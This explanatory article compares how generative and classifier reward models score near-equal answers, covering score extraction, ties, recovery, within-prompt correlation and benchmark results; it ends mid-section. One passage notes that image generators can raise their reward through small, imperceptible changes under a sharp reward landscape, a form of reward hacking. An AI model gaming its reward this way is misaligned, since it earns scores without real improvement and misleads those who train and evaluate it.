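# Why generative reward models often score several good answers alike, and how classifier reward models differ

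## How the two kinds of reward model produce a score

A reward model grades a response to a prompt. Developers of large language models use reward models where human opinions of answers would help but collecting millions of them is impractical. The two main designs are classifier and generative reward models. A classifier reward model takes in the prompt and a response and outputs a single number, and it is trained on pairs of answers with the better one marked. A generative reward model is a language model that grades by producing text, and the grade comes from either that text or the model's token probabilities.

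Classifier reward models came first, and by 2022 they were a standard part of training chat models. They are based on a rule for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of ordinary chat models given a grading prompt, which are usually called LLM judges. By the end of that year, researchers were also training language models specifically to grade.

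Zheng and colleagues noted that a judge that grades one answer at a time may miss subtle differences between two particular answers. The general complaint is that generative reward models score several good answers alike where classifiers separate them. How far this is true depends heavily on how the grade is extracted from the model.

### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. A language model produces N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the program keeps the response with the highest score. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran this with 113 reward models, each of which ranked 16 candidate answers per prompt. Best-of-N does not change the model that wrote the answers, and it uses only the top of the ranking, so the size of the winner's lead makes no difference.

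A tie for the highest score matters because the program then needs another way to choose. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, shuffle the responses before picking the one with the highest score, which breaks ties at random. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) breaks ties conservatively to avoid rewarding a judge that fails to tell responses apart.

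In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as their order. The policy, meaning the language model in training, writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual objective as the average reward minus a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. Some algorithms, including GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), directly compare each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt.

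### The classifier and the Bradley-Terry rule

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, the layers produce a long list of numbers called the hidden state. To predict the next token, the output layer turns the latest hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

To build a classifier, developers take off this output layer and fit a much smaller one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, sets out the standard version in code. The prompt and the response go in together as one sequence. The program picks out the hidden state at the last real token, which is the only position where a model that works from left to right has the whole response behind it. A linear layer multiplies each entry of that hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results:

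r = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w the list of weights, b a constant and r the score, which has no upper or lower limit. The model generates no text and gives the same prompt and response the same score every time. As Liu and colleagues point out, running it repeatedly and pooling the results therefore gains almost nothing.

The number means little on its own. What gives it a meaning is the Bradley-Terry rule, which turns a difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

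P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and as one answer's lead grows, the probability that it is preferred approaches 100% without ever reaching it. Lambert stresses that only differences matter, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the predicted preferences. The model is trained on pairs of answers with a loss built from this same formula, which pushes the better answer's score above the worse one's.

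Suppose someone asks how to keep a basil plant alive indoors and gets four answers. A, B and C give sound advice, with small differences in clarity and detail. D recommends keeping the plant in a dark cupboard. In this example, the answers have the following true utilities on the Bradley-Terry scale.

| Answer | True utility | Share of people who prefer A to it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | – |
| B | 1.8 | 55% |
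| C | 1.7 | 57% |
| D | −1.0 | 95% |

A, B and C are all good answers, and people have only a weak preference among them. A classifier that had learned these utilities perfectly would output 2.0, 1.8, 1.7 and −1.0, or those numbers shifted by any constant, and best-of-four would return A. A grader that tied the three good answers and picked one at random would still avoid D, and its average utility would be 1.83, which is 0.17 below the best available.

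The rule also works in reverse. Mahan and colleagues take the logarithm of the odds to recover the difference in scores, so a preference of 55% against 45% corresponds to a gap of 0.2. Any grader that outputs a preference probability therefore implies a score gap between two answers, even if it never computes a score for either.

"Classifier" also covers a few related designs. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes models that take in a pair of responses at once and models that output several scores for different qualities. The term also covers verifiers for mathematics, which are trained on single solutions labelled correct or incorrect and output a number between 0 and 1. Generative graders are usually compared with the model that is trained on pairs and outputs one unbounded score.

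### Four ways to get a grade from a generative model

A generative reward model keeps the language model's output layer, which a classifier reward model lacks, so it still produces tokens or token probabilities. It may be an off-the-shelf chat model with a grading prompt or a model trained on preference data, and either kind may write out reasoning before giving a grade. The form of the grade can vary in all of these cases. Generative reward models differ from one another in how they score near-equal answers about as much as some of them differ from classifiers.

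A generative reward model can score a response by writing a grade, typically from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10, which a small program then extracts from the model's text. Zheng and colleagues call this single-answer grading. It is also known as pointwise scoring, because each prompt contains only one response. On a ten-point scale, the grade can take only ten values, even if the model's internal state distinguishes the responses more finely.

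Developers can get a finer score by sampling the model several times and adding up the results. Liu and colleagues have their model write a critique and an integer from 1 to 10 for each response, repeat this up to 32 times with some randomness, and sum the integers. With 32 samples, the total can be any integer from 32 to 320, which gives 289 possible scores instead of ten. Their averaged benchmark result rose from 67.9 with one sample to 71.0 with 32. The finer scale can't explain all of that gain, because each sample also adds a new set of grading principles and a new critique. They also call their method pointwise, although the model may see several responses in the same prompt, which lets it compare them.

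**An expected score.** Before the model writes "8" it has a probability for "7", for "8", for "9" and so on, and writing a single number throws most of this away. The alternative is to multiply each possible score by its probability and add up:

expected score = Σ s × p(s)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the best-known version, G-Eval, which rescales the probabilities of the tokens 1 to 5 so that they sum to one, then uses them to compute a weighted average. This average can fall anywhere between the grades and reflects the model's uncertainty, which a single written digit would discard. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) also scores this way, and it represents a human rating of 3.7 as a 30% probability on 3 and a 70% probability on 4.

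When a commercial model does not provide its token probabilities, sampling can replace them. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) samples about 100 outputs for each item and averages their scores. *Which is better?* (2023) compares the three ways of getting a score: the number as written, the probability-weighted sum, and the average over samples. It notes that the weighted sum gives a more continuous score.

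A yes-or-no question reduces the scale to two points. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) show the model a solution to a mathematics problem, ask whether the answer is correct, and use the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. This is the expected score if "Yes" counts as 1 and "No" as 0. In their stronger version, the model first writes out a check of the solution, and they average the probability over 32 such checks. In one example, the solution to a word problem about streaming subscriptions overlooks the word "each". A discriminative verifier, which is a classifier, gave this wrong solution 0.999, while the average over written checks was 0.0015. The example is hand-picked, and whether a mathematics answer is correct is much easier to settle than whether A's advice on basil is better than B's.

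Some generative reward models use a **verdict-token probability** as the score. The model receives two responses and indicates the better one with a single token, such as "A" or "B". The score is the probability it assigns to that token. Mahan and colleagues build their models this way, with and without written reasoning before the verdict. If the probabilities are calculated over only the two verdict tokens, they have the Bradley-Terry form: the probability of "A" is the logistic function of the model's raw output for "A" minus its raw output for "B".

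A classifier computes r(A) without using B, so its preferences always form a single order. A pairwise model makes a new comparison for each pair, so it can favour A over B, B over C and C over A. Mahan and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage because human preferences may not fit on a single scale either.

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning still need a number for each response. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) get one by having a language model write a reference response and comparing every candidate with it. They run each comparison twice, once with the candidate first and once with it second, and average the two probabilities that the candidate is better, which gives a reward between 0 and 1. Comparing 16 candidates with one reference takes 32 calls to the reward model, whereas comparing all 120 pairs of candidates in both orders would take 240.

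In a **direct choice**, the developer ignores the probabilities and keeps only the verdict. With two responses, this is a pairwise judgement, and the prompt may allow a tie, as Zheng and colleagues' does. With more than two, it is selection. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) includes a prompt that shows four answers and requires exactly one winner. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) has its judges pick the best of four responses shown in shuffled order.

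The order matters because judges can favour a position. Zheng and colleagues sampled two answers to each question from the same model, so that the pairs were very similar, and checked whether the verdict stayed the same when they swapped the answers. It did in 65.0% of cases for GPT-4, 46.2% for GPT-3.5 and 23.8% for Claude-v1. Those models are long out of date, so the rates should not be applied to current judges. Their remedy is to count a win only if the same answer wins in both orders, and otherwise record a tie. Under that rule, a judge can still produce many ties even if its prompt has no tie option. Most will be on near-equal answers, where a slight preference for one position is enough to flip the verdict.

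Published comparisons sometimes mix these interfaces. In *JudgeBench* (2024), classifiers score each response independently, while pairwise LLM judges are given both. Malik and colleagues tested each generative model both by having it pick the best of four responses and by having it rate each response alone, then reported the better result for each model. This is fair to the models, but it means that a single column of results combines two quite different kinds of grading.

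The basil answers show how much a score can depend on the interface. Suppose a judge model has the following probabilities when it grades each answer alone on a ten-point scale. The figures are invented, and the written score is the most probable one.

| Answer | Probability of each score | Written score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7: 20%, 8: 60%, 9: 20% | 8 | 8.00 |
| B | 7: 25%, 8: 60%, 9: 15% | 8 | 7.90 |
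| C | 7: 30%, 8: 55%, 9: 15% | 8 | 7.85 |
| D | 2: 20%, 3: 60%, 4: 20% | 3 | 3.00 |

The written scores tie all three good answers, while the expected scores put them in the right order by slim margins. Suppose the same model then compares A with B, and gives A's token a probability of 62% when A comes first and 46% when A comes second. The average is 54%, close to the 55% of people who prefer A. But a developer who keeps only the verdicts sees one win for each answer and records a tie. If the model instead picks A from all four answers at once, B and C get the same result as D, even though they nearly won.

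## What it means to tell good answers apart

People who say a generative grader "collapses" good answers may mean that it gives them the same score, as with the written basil scores, or scores that barely differ, as with the expected scores. They may also mean that it gives the answers clearly different scores but ranks them in the wrong order.

### Ties, thin margins and wrong orders

The table shows all three failures on the basil answers, whose true utilities are 2.0, 1.8, 1.7 and −1.0. The first two rows repeat the earlier scores, and the third is for an invented classifier.

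| Grader | A | B | C | D | Best-of-four returns | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written score | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 | A, B or C at random | 1.83 |
| Expected score | 8.00 | 7.90 | 7.85 | 3.00 | A | 2.00 |
| Misordering classifier | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.6 | −2.0 | C | 1.70 |

The invented classifier has no ties, and its gaps among the good answers are by far the widest relative to its full range. It still does worst, and worse than picking A, B or C at random.

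Thin margins do no harm in best-of-N but can matter in training. In *RRC*, a method for training with generative reward models, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask for two properties in a reward. Order preservation means that the better of two answers always gets the higher reward. Margin awareness means that the difference in reward is proportional to the difference in quality. The expected scores above preserve order but are not margin-aware. A's true lead over B is one fifteenth of its lead over D, but in the expected scores it is only one fiftieth. A small margin between A and B is correct because A is only slightly better, but it becomes a mistake when it is too small relative to the grader's other margins.

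A developer can widen small gaps between scores with simple arithmetic, but ties and wrong orders are harder to fix. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, proves that a strictly increasing transformation of the scores never changes which answer comes top and leaves tied answers tied. Stretching the scale also stretches the noise. If rerunning the judge moves each score by about 0.1, the order of A and B is unreliable however much the scale is stretched.

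### Three meanings of a smooth landscape

Researchers often describe a reward as a landscape in which each answer is a place and its score is the height there. They use "smooth" and "flat" to mean different things.

Scoring good answers alike can mean giving similar scores to similar answers. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026), which deals with image generators, treats this kind of flatness as desirable. Where the reward landscape is sharp, a generator can raise its reward a lot by making small changes to an image that people do not see as improvements. In one experiment, images did worse on a measure of human preference as the landscape became sharper (correlation −0.80).

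Telling good answers apart can also mean giving scores that vary continuously instead of in steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a right-or-wrong reward as two flat plateaus with a cliff between them, and recommends partial credit because it creates a slope. Flatness is a problem here, although it was an advantage for the image generators.

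The third landscape belongs to the training objective. Each place is now a version of the policy, and the height is the average reward of everything that version writes. This landscape is flat when the reward model barely separates the answers the policy is likely to write, however accurate the ranking, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*

A written score from 1 to 10 changes in steps, and in the basil example the good answers all get the same score. The expected score is continuous, but with the probabilities in that example it is nearly the same for each good answer. Replacing a written score with a continuous one therefore does not guarantee useful separation. A judge that spread its probabilities differently could give A, B and C expected scores of 8.9, 8.1 and 7.4, and a judge that wrote 9, 8 and 7 would also separate them, even though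 its scores change in steps.

Whether the training objective has a slope also depends on the policy. Suppose a policy writes D a quarter of the time. D gets a written score of 3 and every other answer gets 8, so training makes D less likely. Once the policy writes only A, B and C, every answer gets 8 and the scores provide no further training signal.

### Measuring selection within a prompt

The tie rate is the share of pairs of answers to the same prompt that receive the same score. The written basil scores of 8, 8, 8 and 3 tie three of the six pairs, a rate of 50%. Scores of 8, 3, 3 and 3 would also tie half the pairs, but best-of-four would have a clear winner, so Landesberg also counts how often two or more answers share the top score.

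A low tie rate is not always good. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) studied automatic metrics for machine translation, including regression metrics, which output a decimal number much as a classifier does. Given pairs of translations of the same text, two leading regression metrics gave both translations the same score in 0.1% to 1.3% of pairs, while scores prompted from GPT-4 tied in 47% to 70%. But expert human raters' scores tied in 42% to 53% of pairs, mostly because neither translation had any errors.

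Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the problem with six translations that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it misorders one of the 15 pairs. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it wrongly ranks all six pairs among the four equal translations. Several standard ranking statistics rate the second metric about as highly as the first, or higher. If a correctly predicted tie counts as a correct answer, the first metric scores 93% and the second 60%. This puts metrics that almost never tie at a disadvantage, so they also use a procedure that adds ties to the metrics' scores before comparing them.

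Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the grader gives its highest score to the best answer. If ties are broken at random, a grader that ties four answers gets 25%. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a harsher rule for generative graders in scoring mode, counting an item as wrong if a worse answer gets the same score as the best one. A grader that tied everything would then get 0%, which is worse than random guessing. The choice of rule can therefore move a generative grader far down a leaderboard even if its scores don't change.

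Top-1 accuracy also treats every miss alike, whether the grader picked B or D. Recovery takes the size of the loss into account. It is the share of the gain from perfect selection over random choice that the grader achieves:

recovery = (quality of the grader's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

All three quantities are averages over prompts. A recovery of 100% means perfect selection, 0% means no improvement on a random pick, and a negative value means worse than a random pick.

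Landesberg gives a case with four answers whose qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Perfect selection returns 0.90. If the grader ties all four, the program picks at random and the expected quality is

(0.90 + 0.70 + 0.69 + 0.68) / 4 = 0.7425

or about 0.74. The tie costs 0.16 and recovery is zero. Nearly all of that loss comes from failing to notice the one answer that stands out. A grader that put the 0.90 answer first and tied the other three would lose nothing, and if the best answer were worth only 0.71, a four-way tie would cost less than 0.02.

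Recovery also depends heavily on which answers are in the set. A random pick from the four basil answers has an average utility of 1.125, and the best pick has 2.0. Picking by the tied written scores averages 1.83, so recovery is 81% even though top-1 accuracy is only 33%. Almost all the gain comes from avoiding D. Without D, a random pick already averages 1.83, so the tied scores' recovery falls to zero. The misordering classifier's recovery falls from 66% with D to −80% without it.

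### Why pooled agreement can mislead

Developers often check a grader with a single correlation between its scores and a set of reference scores, pooled over every answer to every prompt. This mixes two abilities. Landesberg separates them by splitting each score into two parts:

score = average for the prompt + deviation of the answer from that average

The average score for a prompt captures what its answers have in common, such as the difficulty of the question. Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, so only the deviations from that average affect which answer it picks. The within-prompt correlation is the correlation between the grader's deviations and the reference's.

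An invented example with two questions shows how far apart the two correlations can be.

| Question | Answer | Reference quality | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Easy | 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Easy | 3 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Hard | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Hard | 3 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The pooled correlation over the six answers is 0.99 because the grader's scores reflect which question is hard. But the within-prompt correlation is −1, so the grader gives the worst answer the highest score on both questions.

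Real graders are less extreme than this example, but the variance in real data can have a similar structure. In Landesberg's main dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in reference quality and 74% of the variance in the judge's scores. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference quality when all prompts were pooled, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Landesberg also sketches a proof that any pooled correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with any recovery from 0% to 100%, so even a high pooled correlation doesn't guarantee high recovery.

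Translation researchers found the same pattern earlier. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) reports that metrics correlate less with human judgements when the comparison is restricted to translations of the same source text. It suggests this may be because most of these metrics are trained to predict the quality of one translation at a time. If that explanation is right, a classifier reward model should have some advantage in comparing answers to the same prompt, because it learns from pairs of such answers, though this would still need direct evidence.

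Recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, ρ, if deviations in quality follow a normal distribution, the grader's scores are true quality plus normal noise, rescaled to have the same spread as quality, and there are no ties. Under these assumptions, an answer that scores s standard deviations above average has an expected quality ρ × s standard deviations above average. Scores and quality have the same distribution, so the top score is on average as far above the mean as the top quality. The grader's pick therefore achieves, on average, a fraction ρ of the best possible gain. A correlation of 0.3 would mean a recovery of 30%. Ties and irregular noise can make a real grader's recovery differ from its correlation.

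Pooled agreement is useful to a developer who wants to know which of two language models is better on average. That comparison requires scores that are right across many prompts, and errors within prompts can largely cancel out.

### The test for near-equal answers

A grader can tell good answers apart only if it orders near-equal pairs correctly more often than chance. Giving them different scores is not enough. Suppose a program adds a random decimal to each of the three written 8s, so that A gets 8.31, B 8.07 and C 8.64. This removes the ties, but the order of any pair is right only half the time, and recovery among the good answers still averages zero. Huang and colleagues write that classifiers avoid the problem of ties because they always give different responses different scores, but adding random decimals does this too.

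Classifiers sometimes give different scores to equally good answers. In an example from *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), a classifier scored "Color cinematography" 7.719 and "Color motion-picture photography" 7.469, though both are correct and mean the same thing. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, that gap predicts that 56% of people would prefer the first. On the basil question, the real preference for A over B is 55%, so you cannot tell from the size of a gap whether it reflects a real difference.

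Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, measure two abilities separately. Discriminative ability is the chance that the better of two unequal answers scores higher, and specificity is the chance that two equally good answers score the same. They illustrate the difference with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Hsieh Su-wei and Barbora Strýcová won the women's doubles together, but the classifier Skywork V1 gave them −8.2 and −1.7. Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, scored −19.3, below the −18.8 for Jack Sock, who won nothing that year. With gaps of up to 3 points counted as ties, Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 83% and a specificity of 25% on this prompt. This is only one prompt, but it shows that a classifier can be good at rejecting wrong answers and still order the right ones arbitrarily.

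Malik and colleagues include 102 prompts of this kind in RewardBench 2, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A grader does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the margin between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. These prompts test whether a grader gives equally good answers very different scores, but they can't test whether it detects small real differences, because "red" is no better than "green". Testing that requires pairs like A and B, where people have a weak preference.

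Accuracy on close pairs should be reported separately because high accuracy on easy pairs can hide poor accuracy on close ones. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds that judges become more accurate as the gap in rank between two responses grows. It also argues that widely separated pairs are a better measure of a judge's quality, and that mistakes on close pairs have little impact. That is reasonable when the responses vary a lot in quality, since choosing response B over the better response A loses 0.2 in quality, while choosing D over A loses 3. But a strong policy may rarely write anything as bad as D, and then most of the pairs the grader compares are close.

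Ties should count as half right in this test, because breaking them at random gets half of them right on average. If a grader ties 60% of near-equal pairs and orders 80% of the rest correctly, its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 80% = 62%. Reporting only the 80% would leave out the tied pairs, which are the majority.

The maximum possible agreement with people's verdicts is also low. If 55% of people prefer A to B, a grader that always picks A will agree with only 55% of individual verdicts. With 100 such pairs and one verdict on each, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a perfect grader would be hard to distinguish from random guessing. Nearly 400 pairs are needed for an observed 55% to be clearly above chance by the usual 95% standard. Using the majority of several verdicts on each pair raises the maximum, but slowly when opinion is this evenly split.

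## Why written scores pile up on the same number

Suppose a grader reads the four basil answers one at a time and marks each out of ten. Its instructions describe a 9 as accurate, practical and clear, with only trivial flaws. It writes 9 for A, B and C, and 4 for D. This correctly rules out D, the dark cupboard answer, but the best-of-four choice among the other three is then random.

Several things can produce those three 9s. The scale has few steps, and the grader may use only some of them. The program keeps the most likely score and discards the probabilities of the other scores. The grader also compares each answer with a fixed standard that A, B and C all meet, without seeing the other answers. Researchers have tested the size and limits of the scale directly, but they have compared grading each answer alone mainly with methods that change other things too. The idea that most answers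 look good when read alone is plausible but largely untested.

### How a good grader can write 9, 9, 9, 4

Rounding alone can produce tied scores. If the grader's unrounded scores for the four answers were 9.2, 8.9, 8.7 and 4.2, they would match the true utilities almost exactly, apart from the change of scale. But one point on this scale is worth 0.6 in utility, three times the gap between A and B, so rounding to whole numbers gives 9, 9, 9 and 4. Three 9s are also a correct response, because the grader was prompted to rate how good each answer is, not to pick the best.

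Decoding can hide small differences between answers, much as rounding does. Suppose the grader gives answer A a 10% chance of an 8, 55% of a 9 and 35% of a 10, and gives answer B 15%, 60% and 25% for the same scores. These probabilities favor A, but under greedy decoding, which always writes the most likely token, both answers get a 9. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that different score probabilities can produce the same written score, although the proof doesn't establish how often this happens in practice.

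Many developers sample the score instead, so each number comes up in proportion to its probability. With these probabilities, A and B tie in 43% of draws, A scores higher in 35% and B scores higher in 22%. Sampling removes more than half of the ties, but many of the new rankings are wrong. If the program breaks the remaining ties at random, A ranks above B 56% of the time, compared with 50% under greedy decoding.

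In practice, a judge model's scores vary a good deal when it scores the same response repeatedly. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judge models score each response ten times. The most stable judges gave their most common score 70% to 80% of the time, and the least stable 40% to 50%.

### What a finer scale changes

If a grader used k scores equally often, two unrelated answers would tie in one case out of k. That is 20% on a five-point scale, 10% on a ten-point scale and about 1% on a scale from 0 to 100. When it uses some scores more than others, the chance of a tie is the sum of the squared shares:

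P(tie) = Σ share(s)²

A grader that gives 80% of answers the same score will tie at least 64% of unrelated pairs, no matter how many other scores the scale has.

Girrbach and colleagues tested two scales on 5,000 prompts, each with one response that GPT-4 preferred and one that it rejected. The judges scored each response separately. The figures below are averages of the published results for the 12 judges.

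| Outcome | Scale of 1 to 5 | Scale of 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response scores higher | 34% | 43% |
| Tie | 53% | 36% |
| Rejected response scores higher | 13% | 21% |
| Accuracy with ties broken at random | 60% | 61% |

Doubling the number of steps removed about a third of the ties but barely changed accuracy. The share of correct orders rose by about nine points and the share of wrong ones by about eight, which is close to what random decimals would have produced. Llama 3 70B gained the most, from 71% to 75%, while the others changed by about two points or less. Some of the wrong orders may be sampling noise, since the judges did not use greedy decoding.

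Ties are common even on a scale of 0 to 100. Landesberg had GPT-5 use that scale to score four candidate answers per prompt independently. It used only about 20 different values, 67% of pairs tied, and the top score was shared in 99% of cases. Landesberg attributes this to the small number of values, but 20 values used equally often would tie only 5% of unrelated pairs, so the scores must also have been close together within each prompt. Some bunching is expected because answers to the same prompt share its difficulty. When GPT-5 compared two tied answers directly, it usually picked the better one, so it could often distinguish answers it had scored the same.

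Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared ranges of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 using six judge models and 12 graduate students. Every scale allowed fractions, so even the shortest could express small differences. Across 150 items, agreement between the average model score and the average human score, where 1 means identical scores, was 0.853 on 0–5, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. On the open-ended questions of MT-Bench, agreement was lowest on 0–100, at 0.470. These results are indirect evidence about ties, because they compare scores across different items rather than among answers to one prompt. Still, they give no reason to think a wider range makes a judge's scores more accurate.

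### Uneven use of the scale

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of how a recent judge uses its scale. The researchers kept the answers, criteria and judge fixed and changed only the numerical limits in the prompt, across 13 main scales and several extra ranges. GPT-5-mini wrote the answers and judged them one at a time. On a scale of 0 to 5, it gave exactly 5 to 78.9% of 2,284 answers. By the formula above, at least 62% of pairs drawn at random from that pool would tie.

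Some of those 5s are deserved, because many of the questions were in mathematics, science or programming, where a correct answer should get full marks. But scores were also high on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts where judges assess general quality. They averaged 97.4% of the maximum on the 0–5 scale and 93.3% on the 0–100 scale, which leaves little room to rank good answers. Kim and colleagues did not measure ties between answers to the same prompt.

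Moving the limits of the scale showed that the judge tends partly toward the top of the scale and partly toward particular numbers. When the range ran from 0.74 to 15.74, its most common score was the maximum, 15.74, which it gave to 42.0% of answers. When the range ran from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 58.5% of them 7.0, which is below the maximum. On a range of 3.7 to 4.7, its most common score was 4.6. Because the answers stayed the same, this directly tests the habit of using some numbers more than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the cause of the habit is still unclear.

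They also tried telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct answer. For programming problems scored on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge then gave the maximum to 65.7% of answers, compared with 11.4% when the prompt only listed the allowed scores. The instruction made scores more comparable between scales, as intended, but it also led the judge to give more answers the same score.

Bunched scores can still be good enough for comparing models. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade eight language models on six of the scales, and the ranking by average score was the same on all six.

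Scores don't always pile up at the top of the scale, and some judges' scores hardly pile up at all. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), on research-level mathematics, two GPT-OSS judges spread their scores over much of a 1–10 scale, while two Qwen3 judges gave mostly scores near 10. *MAGIC* (2025) found that Gemma 3 12B kept its essay scores close to the middle of the scale, while human graders used the full range. High scores are common, but a developer needs to check a judge's scores on a given task before assuming they will cluster near the top.

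### Scoring against selection on long answers

Long-form RewardBench compares grading each response on its own with seeing all the candidates at once. It covers question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning, with a few hundred prompts in each. The responses average about 3,000 tokens. In the first four areas, each prompt has one chosen response and three rejected ones, and the reward model must identify the chosen one. Each reasoning prompt has only one rejected response, because it was hard to find three incorrect solutions for every correct one.

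The reasoning labels depend on whether the solution is correct, but the labels in the other four areas come from language models. GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each prompt and scored every response against them. Huang and colleagues then picked one response at random and three that had scored lower, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked that the first was clearly better than each of the other three. Accuracy in these four areas therefore measures agreement with two generative graders, not with people.

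Huang and colleagues tested more than 20 reward models. The classifiers scored each response, as did the generative models in scoring mode. In selection mode, the generative models received all the candidates together and picked the best. The last column below, which is not from the benchmark, gives the highest accuracy that scoring mode could have reached if ties had been broken at random.

| Model | Scoring mode | Selection mode | Most that random tie-breaking could give scoring mode |
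|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.8% | 73.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.1% | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4o | 41.1% | 60.9% | 70.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.7% | 69.2% | 68.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.2% | 69.0% | 64.6% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to generative models often giving identical scores to responses of similar quality. Such ties very likely explain part of it. On prompts with retrieved documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 6.8% in scoring mode, while picking one of four responses at random would get 25%. A grader that never gave ties could do that badly only by systematically scoring worse responses higher. Frequent ties are a much simpler explanation, because the benchmark counts them as errors.

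Part of the gap therefore comes from the scoring rule. The last column assumes that every miss was a tie for first place between the chosen response and one other, so choosing at random would get half of them right. The true figure lies between the first column and the last, because four-way ties would gain less and misses where a rejected response scored strictly higher would gain nothing. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, the rule could in principle account for the whole gap. It can't for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the retrieved-document prompts, where random tie-breaking could raise the score to 53.4% at most, still 16 points below its 69.4% in selection mode.

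GPT-4o reached only 41.1% in scoring mode, which is a little surprising because its own scores helped produce the labels. It had separated these responses when it scored them against weighted criteria. Adding up several criteria gives a finer-grained score than one overall grade, which may explain some of the difference. However, the benchmark doesn't isolate that effect, and Gemini's check also changed which items were included.

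Accuracy in scoring mode can also be low because a model fails to produce a usable grade, which has nothing to do with near-equal answers. Three generative models fine-tuned as judges often failed in this way. Selene-1-Mini, for instance, gave invalid output on 71.2% of the best-of-four items in scoring mode, compared with 7.9% in selection mode.

In selection mode, the best generative models scored almost as high as the best classifier. The classifier Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B came first with 74.9%, and GPT-4.1 got 74.6%. On reasoning, most classifiers scored around 70%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.2%. Much of the classifiers' large scoring-mode lead on long answers disappears when the generative models can compare the candidates, so the scoring-mode results are misleading on their own.

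A grader may also give two answers the same score because it has missed the difference between them. Huang and colleagues tested this by inserting false or harmful statements into responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and putting similar but harmless text at the same points in a second copy. GPT-4o, the generative model, became less accurate as the responses grew longer and did worst when the errors were in the middle. The accuracy of a Skywork classifier with 8 billion parameters varied less with length, but it did better when the errors came near the end. Because the test included only one model of each kind, the differences may reflect these two models more than the designs. Huang and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on preference pairs of different lengths. The classifiers performed about equally well whatever the length, while the generative models tended to do better after training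 on longer responses.

### Written scores with the other answers in view

Selection mode shows the grader all the candidates and also stops asking it for written scores. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of machine translation, comes closer to separating these two changes. Judges saw translations either alone or in a group, and wrote scores in both cases. The study counted how often a translation received the maximum allowed score. The ranges below cover seven test sets.

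| Judge | Maximum scores when grading alone | Maximum scores when grading as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28–64% | 22–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 19–47% | 3–13% |

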